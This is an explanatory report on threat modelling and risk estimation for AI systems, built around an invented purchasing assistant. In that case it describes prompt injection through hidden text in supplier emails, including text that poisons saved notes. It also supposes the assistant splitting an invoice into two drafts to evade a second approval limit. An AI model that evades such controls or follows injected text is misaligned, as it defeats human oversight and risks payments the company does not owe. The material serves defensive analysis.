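von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe a real case at a legal advisory company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. An architect drew the planned system with a tool that matches the parts of a drawing to published catalogues of threats. The tool identified ten assets. The company had named the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal, which reduced the ten to four, and the architect examined one of them, customer information,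 more closely.

The tool suggested six threats to the system. Three remained after the architect filtered out threats from model development, since the company would not train the model on customer data. The company then set aside theft from its customer database, because it already faced that risk. The remaining two threats were sensitive data leaking through the prompt and sensitive data appearing in the output.

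Every exclusion had a stated reason, but some of the reasons were weak. The architect left out the case files because they came from an outside service and so were not directly critical to the company. Later in the study, copyrighted text from those files appears as the possible cause of a legal dispute. Theft from the customer database was an old risk, but connecting a language model to the database may give a thief a new way in. Discarding threats one at a time is safer than dropping whole assets at the start.

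### STRIDE

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is named after six kinds of security violation: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). Analysts ask which of the six could occur either at each part of the diagram or at each interaction between parts.

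The purchasing team starts where an email enters the model's input:

- Spoofing: a fraudster writes in the name of a real supplier.
- Tampering: hidden text in an invoice changes the saved notes.
- Repudiation: the log contains the draft payment but not the email behind it, so nobody can later show why the money went out.
- Information disclosure: a supplier hides an instruction to look up a competitor's prices and write them in the reference line. The assistant cannot send email, but the supplier can read its own bank statement.
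- Denial of service: someone floods the mailbox with very long emails.
- Elevation of privilege: an outsider's text makes use of the assistant's database account.

That is a useful result for an hour's work. The categories need some stretching to fit AI. *STRIDE-AI* counts contaminated training data as tampering, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) as elevation of privilege. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) raises the more basic objection that STRIDE does not model emergent behaviour or an agent's reasoning very well. For example, all six categories describe security violations, so none of them prompts the team to ask what the purchasing assistant might do when nobody is attacking it.

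### Asset-centred modelling

In asset-centred modelling, the team starts from the things worth protecting and asks how far each actor could read or change them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identify eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for the model, its data and its training), and the criteria and results of validation or monitoring. They grade an attacker's access by nine capabilities, of which four concern reading, four concern writing, and one is the ability to withhold an asset from others.

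The capability that matters most for the purchasing assistant is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call it uniquely prevalent and devastating for AI, because it is all an attacker needs for prompt injection. Control over one component usually gives weaker control over the whole. For example, a fraudster chooses every word of an email but only contributes to the input that contains it. Control also passes from one asset to the next, so anyone who can change an input can influence the output.

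With these rules, the team can trace the attack on the saved notes without ATLAS. In March, a supplier sends an email containing a hidden sentence, which becomes part of the model's input. The sentence influences the output, and the software saves part of that output as a note. In April, the software includes the note in a new input, and it does the same for every later input about that supplier's invoices.

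The team can also reuse the analysis. When a new attack appears, the team uses the table of capabilities to check whether the attack needs anything more than an outsider already has, instead of re-examining the product as it would with a catalogue of attacks. However, the eight types cover only AI assets, so the team has to add money, the asset this company cares about most. The method also assumes an adversary throughout.

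### STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering. Analysts model a system as a hierarchy of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), they work from losses to hazards, from hazards to unsafe control actions, and from unsafe control actions to the safety constraints that prevent them. The method lets analysts find accidents in which every component works as designed.

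An unsafe control action is a command that causes harm in a particular situation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) sets out checks for whether a command could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives examples for an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller is unsafe if it does not brake during an emergency landing, brakes during the take-off roll, brakes too late after a rejected take-off, or stops braking too early during a landing.

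For the purchasing assistant, the loss is paying money that the company did not owe. The hazard is an approved payment for a debt that does not exist, and the command to examine is "prepare a payment". The command could be absent if the assistant treats an invoice as advertising, and the unpaid supplier could then stop delivering. It could be mistimed if the assistant prepares the payment before the goods arrive. It could be incorrect if the company has already paid.

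The analysts then look for a loss scenario, the circumstances that would lead to the unsafe command. Suppose the company has paid an invoice, but before the payment arrives, the supplier sends a reminder with the original invoice attached. The assistant treats the attachment as a new invoice, because the order database records what the company ordered but not what it has paid. The account is in the register, so the payment service accepts it. The amount matches a real order, so the clerk approves the payment.

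The company pays twice, although there was no attacker and no component failed. The cause is missing feedback. The payment service has a record of the first payment, but that record never reaches the assistant or the clerk's screen. None of STRIDE's six categories would have led the team to this problem.

STPA takes longer than STRIDE and requires a good understanding of how the organisation works. Koessler and Schuett give it the lowest of their three grades of recommendation, "encouraged". Language models can do some of the work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, human reviewers judged 39 of 50 generated unsafe control actions correct and useful, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of 50 generated loss scenarios correct and useful. However, the example came from the STPA Handbook, which may have been in the model's training data, and these figures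 don't measure what the model left out.

AI-assisted safety tools also need scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to them and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

Running all three methods on every part of an agent like this one would be wasteful. STRIDE suits the data flows that cross a trust boundary, and STPA suits the few commands that move money or cannot be undone. The asset-centred method is worth the extra effort when a system has a memory or passes text between several models.

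### Threats that no list contains

Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. Blind spots in the assessment method hide some risks until people use the system in conditions that nobody modelled. Wisakanto and colleagues look for these risks by examining the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do.

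The purchasing team tries this. The model can plan several steps ahead, its instructions from the company mention the €10,000 approval limit, and it is allowed to create any number of drafts. The team infers that the assistant, which has been told to clear every invoice by its due date, might split a €14,000 invoice into two drafts of €7,000 when the second clerk is on holiday. Nobody would have told it to evade the limit, and each draft would look normal.

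A group can also reason backwards using the fishbone method, which Koessler and Schuett recommend. It starts from a bad outcome and repeatedly asks how that might occur. For example, the company might be unable to pay anyone for a week because the provider has withdrawn the model and the clerks who used to process invoices by hand have left.

The team should examine controls in the same way, since Gipiškis and colleagues observe that some risk-management measures are themselves sources of risk. For example, the register check might make clerks less careful about amounts. The team should also talk to people outside the project, such as the warehouse manager, who knows how often the company sends goods back when probably nobody who built the assistant does.

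### How well the methods work in tests

Researchers have tested STRIDE more than most other methods, with discouraging results. Mbaka and Tuma gave 45 master's students, most of them working in pairs, about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Pairs who worked through a diagram of the system element by element found an average of 5.3 correct threats, and on average 40% of the threats they reported were correct. Pairs who went interaction by interaction found 5.9, and 43% of their reported threats were correct.

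Results varied widely around the averages. Some pairs found nine or ten correct threats, two found none, and one reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. Some of the errors were incomplete forms, because the researchers marked any threat without a description as wrong. In the original experiment, larger teams had about twice as long and did better, with precision of 0.62 and 0.58. Students in both experiments reported fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. This matters for AI agents because a hidden instruction that uses the assistant's permissions is elevation of privilege.

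Precision does not show which threats a team missed, and Mbaka and Tuma did not measure missed threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen did count them in their study of STRIDE. Any such count depends on a reference list of threats, which experts have to write and which may be incomplete.

Comparisons between methods have rarely shown one to be clearly better. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone might abuse a system), but the difference was not statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma describe another comparison in which a visual method of risk assessment outperformed a textual one, but a replication found the two equivalent.

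The industrial case study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that guides analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. However, 15 of the STRIDE team's threats lacked an attack scenario or a vulnerability, so the researchers could not judge them. That left 12 correct threats from the STRIDE team and 13 from the eSTRIDE team. A team can avoid listing threats that can't be judged by writing out the full path of each one, from the actor to the harm.

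There is less evidence for AI-specific methods. Von der Assen and colleagues had four experts analyse a healthcare platform, and the experts found 44 threats. Seven people without security training then analysed the same platform using a tool that suggests threats from a database. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had identified all the relevant threats. However, the database held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would also have identified all of them. The study does not report how many irrelevant threats participants kept.

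None of these experiments shows that a method finds every threat, and the student results suggest that two teams using the same method will produce different lists. A sensible response is to have two people analyse the riskiest flows separately and then compare their lists. A more elaborate procedure probably won't solve the problem. Practitioners interviewed for a report by the Dutch national cyber security centre, NCSC (2025), preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes, and many thought developers' motivation mattered more than making the exercise compulsory.

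### The assistant's threat list

After merging duplicates, the purchasing team has eight threats. All of them are invented, like the system.

| | Threat | Family | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fraudster's hidden text makes the assistant prepare a payment to the fraudster's account | Attack | STRIDE, spoofing |
| 2 | A registered supplier hides text that makes the assistant accept an inflated invoice | Attack | List of actors |
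| 3 | Hidden text enters the saved notes and affects payments in later months | Attack | Asset-centred modelling |
| 4 | Hidden text makes the assistant put a competitor's prices in a reference line | Attack | STRIDE, information disclosure |
| 5 | A clerk asks the assistant for orders that the clerk's own login would not show | Misuse | List of actors |
| 6 | The assistant splits an invoice to avoid the second approval | Uninstructed action | Search by capability, knowledge and affordance |
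| 7 | The company pays the same invoice twice after a reminder | Error | STPA |
| 8 | The provider withdraws the model and nobody can process invoices by hand | Wide adoption | Fishbone method |

The register check already blocks the first threat, but the threat stays on the list to record why the check exists. The check does not stop the second, sixth and seventh threats, because in those the money goes to a supplier's registered account.

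## Estimating and ranking the risks

The purchasing team cannot work on all eight threats at once, and some may deserve little work. To rank them, the team has to estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. A new AI system has no long record of incidents, so many of these estimates have to come from judgement.

### Risk models

A risk model is a causal path from a source of harm to the harm itself, with a probability or a range at each step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a risk model needs both the path and the estimates. The estimates help in choosing between two controls, and the path helps keep analysts from estimating only what is easiest to measure. The paper recommends that each path include the starting hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between, the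 barriers that might stop them, and the final harm.

Mapping the path from a risk to harm can be useful before anyone adds numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps paths for six catastrophic risks to find the points where a safeguard could interrupt them.

Engineers often draw these paths as trees. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The smallest combinations are the most useful to a designer, especially any that consist of a single failure.

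The purchasing team draws an event tree for its first threat, the fraudster's hidden text. It leaves out the register check for now, to find out what the check is worth. All the figures are invented. The company receives 40 hostile emails a year. The assistant prepares the fraudulent payment in 20% of cases, and the clerks approve half of those, so 10% of the emails succeed. Each success costs €20,000, spread over several payments that go out before the real supplier complains. The expected loss is 40 × 10% × €20,000, or €80,000 a year.

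### What a 500-fold range means for the design

The team is unsure about both the number of emails and the success rate, so it also works out a low and a high case.

| Invented case | Hostile emails a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | €4,000 |
| Central | 40 | 10% | 4 | €80,000 |
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 | €2,000,000 |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, because a 20-fold range for the emails multiplies a 25-fold range for the success rate. (The company would switch the assistant off long before the hundredth theft, so the high case is a rate of loss and not a forecast for the year.)

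A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate how likely the extremes are. It draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the team is 90% confident in each range, treats the two inputs as independent, and gives each a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The 90% range for the annual loss is then roughly €10,000 to €800,000. This is narrower than the range from multiplying the two lowest and the two highest values, because both inputs are rarely extreme at once. The average is a little over €200,000, more than twice the median. These results depend on assumptions that the table did not need, and the inputs may not be independent. A trick that works well will probably attract more fraudsters, so the two inputs would rise together and the range would widen again.

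For some decisions the width of the range doesn't matter. If the register check costs €2,000 to write, it pays for itself within six months even in the low case. The team should build it without refining the estimate further.

Suppose the check were impossible, and the only alternative was to pay someone €60,000 a year to telephone suppliers about every new account. If the calls stopped all the thefts, they would be worth the money in the central case but not in the low one. Because the decision depends on which estimate is right, the team has a reason to narrow the range. In its earlier test, the assistant requested the fraudulent payment after 30 of 500 emails, or 6%, rather than the 20% the team had guessed. If the clerks still approve half, the central estimate falls to €24,000, and the calls no longer look worthwhile.

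The test result is also uncertain. Sampling error alone puts the true rate for emails like these between about 4% and 8%, and a fraudster may write better emails than the testers did. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure. A model that treats their attempts as independent will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations replace this arithmetic with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Its cells are usually coloured from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that national and international standards had encouraged the use of matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. His mathematical analysis found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs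 of hazards, and could rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A hypothetical risk matrix for the purchasing company shows both problems. The team scores likelihood as 2 for one to ten events a year and 3 for more than ten. It scores severity as 2 for a loss of €1,000 to €50,000 per event, then multiplies likelihood by severity.

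- The cell with two scores of 2 covers everything from one loss of €1,000 to ten losses of €50,000, which is another 500-fold range.
- Twelve double payments a year at €1,500 each cost €18,000 and score 6. Five inflated invoices a year at €30,000 each cost €150,000 but score only 4.

The scores are ordinal, so they show which risks rank higher but not by how much. A likelihood of 3 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but it isn't necessarily one and a half times as high, so multiplying the scores makes little sense. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a real example from Cox in which a US military standard's matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

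Drawing the matrix more carefully helps only up to a point. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix agrees with the underlying numbers. If the lowest likelihood band starts at zero, for example, even its most severe cell contains some risks close to zero. Colouring that cell red would rank those risks above larger ones in green, yet the cell also contains the rare catastrophes.

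Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends their use in workshops, saying that they keep participants on track and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. In a separate reply, he objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without the information that people put into them. He compares this to testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which does not reflect how patients use the drug.

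He is right that a sensible group will overrule a silly score, but then the ranking comes from the group's knowledge and the matrix has added little. A matrix works better for displaying estimates people have already made, with units on both axes. The UK government's National Risk Register plots risks this way, using bands of probability. Wisakanto and colleagues also prefer broad bands to exact probabilities for new or very rare events, where there is little data to support anything finer.

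### Asking experts

Where data is missing, someone has to make a judgement, and people tend to misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, such as overestimating the likelihood of recent or vivid events. Structured elicitation tries to limit these errors. Touzet and colleagues recommend a varied panel, a formal procedure, and training in calibration, so that events to which an expert gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The purchasing team can do this on a small scale by asking a clerk, an accountant and a security engineer to each estimate a range before they discuss their estimates.

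Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

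Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

That last figure applies to each risk separately, over five years, if the pragmatic mitigations happen. It is an average of opinions, not an observed frequency. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

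The percentages may also be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists like these often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The financial threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The order of the five most severe risks means little, since their average scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

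A designer shouldn't copy this ranking into a threat model, because it concerns the whole world, not one system. Over-reliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity, but it belongs near the top for the purchasing company, where one clerk approves sixty payments a day.

### From a capability test to a risk

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The result is an input to a risk model, and several other things have to happen before anyone comes to harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to fill in the rest of the path for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

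- the number of people with a given level of scientific training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- how often the police or other obstacles would stop them;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths that would follow.

Righetti used case studies, comparable events and expert judgement to estimate the present chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He then supposed that a future AI system had passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that the system raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. In the other, a panel of judges finds that the attack plans people write with the system's help are satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the estimate rises to about 1.0% a year, with a range of 0.15% to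 13%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These higher estimates are conditional and don't show that any existing model has passed the tests.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which weakens the support their figures provide. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents these lower figures as Righetti's own conclusion.

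The reviewers were less certain about later steps in the path. Their typical range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. So the headline figure is a weak basis for a decision that depends on whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%.

The model is more useful for showing how the steps interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who would try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer who measures laboratory skill and assumes that motivation stays constant could badly underestimate the risk. Unfortunately, Righetti's evidence on how many people would try is among his weakest.

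### Why averages mislead about catastrophes

Two risks with the same average annual loss can need different designs. Suppose the purchasing company faces four thefts of €20,000 a year and, on average, one theft of €4 million every fifty years. Each risk costs an average of €80,000 a year, but the company can pay for the small thefts out of its profits, while the large one would bankrupt it. The chance of going ten years without the large theft is 82%, so a good record is little reassurance. Limiting the service's daily payments to €100,000 would hardly affect the small thefts, but it would reduce the large one to at most €100,000, provided that somebody notices within the day.

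An average is unreliable when rare events dominate it, because there is little data about them. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills once it has taken hold, and most implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, for which there is the least data, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

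Banks deal with this by reporting two figures. Value at risk is the loss a bank expects not to exceed on, for example, 95% of days. Because it leaves out how bad the other 5% could be, banks also calculate the average loss on those days. A design team can similarly record the worst plausible single loss beside the annual average.

### The case for numbers, and the case against

Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for putting numbers on AI risks. Numbers let people weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it and help identify the step at which AI adds most to the danger. People can also compare numbers with later evidence and correct them, which is hard with a word such as "moderate". Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, adds that a company can't use a coloured chart to decide how much money to set aside for losses.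 He recommends simulating how often losses occur and how large they are.

Data for estimating these risks is hard to find. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from a public database and found that 61% involved misuse and 27% unreliable outputs. These are shares of reported incidents. They can't provide a yearly rate for one company, because nobody knows how many systems ran without an incident or how many failures stayed private. Huwyler thinks the low counts for bias and gradual loss of accuracy reflect under-reporting.

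Risk estimates can be falsely precise, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially exact ones, even when the basis is poor. The US Navy guards against this by excluding probabilistic estimates when it certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight. It wants measurements and test results, which an inspector can verify, unlike a probability estimate.

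The purchasing team's estimate was still worth making, because it showed that the register check pays for itself in every case and that whether the telephone calls do depends on one uncertain rate. Reporting "€80,000" without the range would have done harm. A good rule is to give the range and its source, and to check whether the decision changes within it. If it does, the team needs better evidence or a control that works across the whole range.

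### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation or society will accept. It depends on what people value and who bears the harm.

The nuclear industry assesses risk partly through pass-or-fail tests. As Touzet and colleagues describe, designers must show that a reactor can withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a main coolant pipe, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The fuel has to stay below a set temperature, however unlikely the break is. Engineers also estimate the yearly chance of core damage across thousands of possible accidents and compare it with a level of risk set in advance.

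Aviation also combines the two approaches. An aircraft must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, regardless of how likely that failure is. For other hazards, the industry estimates likelihood and severity, and reduces the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

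Touzet and colleagues reviewed these two industries along with cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found both kinds of requirement in all five. They conclude that advanced AI needs both, and that the probability of some harms must be zero. Requiring zero probability goes further than their examples, since a reactor that survives every accident on a list can still have one that nobody listed. They also concede that nobody can yet write a complete list for a general-purpose model or prove how it would behave. A pass-or-fail rule is easier to apply to the ordinary software around a model, such as the payment service.

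A company's directors can decide how much of its own money to risk, but they have a weaker claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that users and the public are the most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments are the most responsible for them. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate. They describe one possible arrangement, in which developers estimate the risks, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

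The purchasing company's finance director sets three limits, invented for this example. Expected losses from the assistant may total no more than €50,000 a year, no single incident may cost more than €100,000, and the system must never pay an unregistered account. The register check meets the third limit. Inflated invoices have an expected loss of €150,000 a year, which exceeds the first limit on its own, so they rank above double payments, at €18,000. If the model were withdrawn, a week without payments could cost more than €100,000 in late fees and stopped deliveries, so this risk moves up the list even though the team thinks it unlikely. A leak of a competitor's prices would cost the company little, but the finance director can't simply accept that risk, because most of the harm would fall on a supplier who never agreed to it.

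## Deciding which attackers the design must withstand

The purchasing team knows from the finance director's limits how much the company may lose, but not how skilled a fraudster the payment service has to stop. Estimates for rare and disastrous attacks are so uncertain that, instead of relying on them, security planners often decide which attackers, with which capabilities, the system has to withstand. They write this down as the "design basis threat", and designers treat it as fixed, much as a bridge engineer treats the heaviest lorry allowed on the road.

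The most formal version of this process comes from nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidance for states with nuclear or other radioactive material. Its *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) describes how a government can turn raw intelligence into rules for a particular plant.

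### From intelligence to a threat statement

The government first assigns roles to the intelligence agencies, the police, the nuclear regulator and the operators (the companies or institutes that run the plants). Operators know what a security measure would cost and what has happened at their own sites.

The agencies then collect information about possible adversaries from several sources, including incidents in other industries. They also consider credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated yet. The IAEA warns that a security system designed only for known threats may not work against later ones.

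Next, analysts judge each piece of information by its source's trustworthiness and technical knowledge, since an honest informant can still be wrong about what an explosive will do to a wall. They describe each adversary's motivation, intent and capability under twenty headings, such as group size, weapons, money, computer skills, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. They record all this in the national threat assessment, but specific attack scenarios come later.

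Officials derive the design basis threat from the assessment in five tasks:

1. They screen out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm, or who have neither the motivation nor the intention to do so.
2. They group the remaining adversaries into types and give each type a realistic combination of abilities. Adding one group's weapons to another group's patience would produce an attacker who does not exist.
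3. They adjust the description for policy. Caution about the future usually raises the assumed capabilities, while cost may lower them.
4. They adapt it to the site, for example to its location and any local threats.
5. They take comments from the other bodies involved, and one responsible authority settles the text.

During the screening, officials have to ignore the defences that a plant already has. If they dropped an armed gang from the list because the plant's outer wall would stop it, the operator could later find no armed gang in the design basis threat and take down the wall. The IAEA also advises caution about dropping a highly capable adversary who seems to lack a motive, and it wants a written reason for every exclusion.

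The finished statement can be as short as the IAEA's model form, which has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers, with spaces for their number, funding, tools, tactics and help from insiders. A weakness of this format is that it combines evidence and policy. If the form lists six attackers, a designer cannot tell whether the intelligence indicated six, or indicated ten and the government could not afford to protect against that many. A team that borrows the method should record the number of attackers it expects separately from the number it decides to protect against, so that it can revise the first when the intelligence changes and the second when the budget changes.

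The purchasing team writes its own version, with invented details. The assistant and payment service must withstand an outsider who can send any number of emails, knows which AI model the company uses, and can spend a month and €5,000 on the attack. They must also withstand a registered supplier with the same skills. The team follows the IAEA's rule on existing defences and keeps the outsider in its version, even though the register check already stops the fraudulent payment.

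### Performance-based and prescriptive rules

A regulator can use the threat assessment to set requirements in two ways. Under performance-based rules, the regulator gives the operator the design basis threat. The operator then works out credible attack scenarios, designs a security system to defeat them and usually submits the plan for approval. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator works out the scenarios itself and tells operators which measures to install, without sharing the threat information. It bases these measures on a representative threat statement, which is less detailed than a design basis threat and covers a whole class of sites.

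A design can meet both a prescriptive rule and a performance-based rule, then fail only the second when the threat changes. Suppose the prescriptive rule requires a vault to have a steel door of a certain thickness, and the performance-based rule requires guards to reach the vault before four intruders with power tools get through the door. The door has the required thickness, the intruders need nine minutes after setting off the alarm, and the guards arrive in six, so the design meets both rules. Then a new cutting tool reduces the nine minutes to five. The design still meets the prescriptive rule because the door is as thick as before, but it fails the performance-based rule because the guards now arrive too late.

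Performance-based rules need more expertise than prescriptive ones, because the operator has to design against an attacker and the regulator has to judge the result. The IAEA therefore suggests performance-based rules for sites where an attack could have severe consequences, and prescriptive rules where the possible harm is smaller. A state can also combine the two.

The last step is maintenance. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of a review cycle, with earlier reviews after a significant attack anywhere, a change in the law or a change in what a plant does. Some threats emerge too quickly for a full review, so a government can agree on alert levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators put in place when it raises the level.

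### Attackers beyond the design basis

A design basis threat always leaves some attackers out. In the nuclear procedure, the state chooses a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility, because an operator may not have the resources to respond. The state has to plan for attackers above that level and coordinate its plan with the operator's, and the operator may still have to help. U.S. regulations, for example, do not require the owners of nuclear power plants to design against attacks by an enemy state.

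The purchasing team puts two attackers outside its design basis. One has taken control of the model provider's servers, and the other has bribed both the keeper of the supplier register and a clerk. The team then has to find out who is responsible for these risks. The provider's contract covers the security of its own servers, and the company's insurance covers theft by employees up to a limit. If the contract had not covered security, nobody would have been responsible for the first risk, and a named manager would have had to accept it.

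### Thresholds that reopen the design

Weapons take years to build, so the US military has to design for the threat that will exist when a weapon enters service. Each major programme has its own threat assessment, the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, programme managers use it to compare what they need with the capabilities adversaries will probably have when the system first becomes operational.

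According to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), analysts write a programme's threat report by taking standard modules on particular threats and explaining how each matters to the programme. A steering group brings together the programme office, intelligence analysts and testers to identify the components and performance targets that the threats could affect. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks the reports for certain top-tier programmes.

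The group also sets critical intelligence parameters. Each is a defined foreign capability, or a threshold, at which the system may no longer do its job. Suppose engineers design an aircraft to operate 250 kilometres from enemy missile launchers. A sensible parameter would be a missile range of more than 250 kilometres. If an adversary tests a missile that flies 280 kilometres, the parameter is "breached", and the programme has to consider new requirements, an upgrade or even a different system.

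With the parameter, unlike a periodic review, the programme decides in advance which evidence would change the design. This helps because engineers who have spent several years on an aircraft have a strong incentive to underrate a new missile. Intelligence analysts can also use the parameter to decide what to watch for. It doesn't cover threats that the steering group failed to imagine, so the programme still needs periodic reviews.

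### Protecting model weights

AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot get them back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to protect weights from increasingly capable attackers and groups attacks into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC).

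| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 experienced professionals, a year | $10 million |
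| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so the same state agency may run an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another. Each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it.

RAND then listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and bribing staff to armed break-ins and military takeover. Experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security.

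RAND used the scores to set five security levels, from Security Level 1 (SL1), which a developer needs against OC1, to SL5, which it needs against OC5. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, then adjusted the assignments with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer who designs only against criminals can leave out the measures against those eight.

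The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about states, physical intrusion and human spies. As a result, the estimates are least reliable for the levels where protection costs the most. RAND thinks they may well be too low, because most state operations never become public.

Each score also applies to a single operation. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A method that looks unpromising for one amateur can still be a serious threat if thousands of amateurs can try it.

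### From the top level to a list of controls

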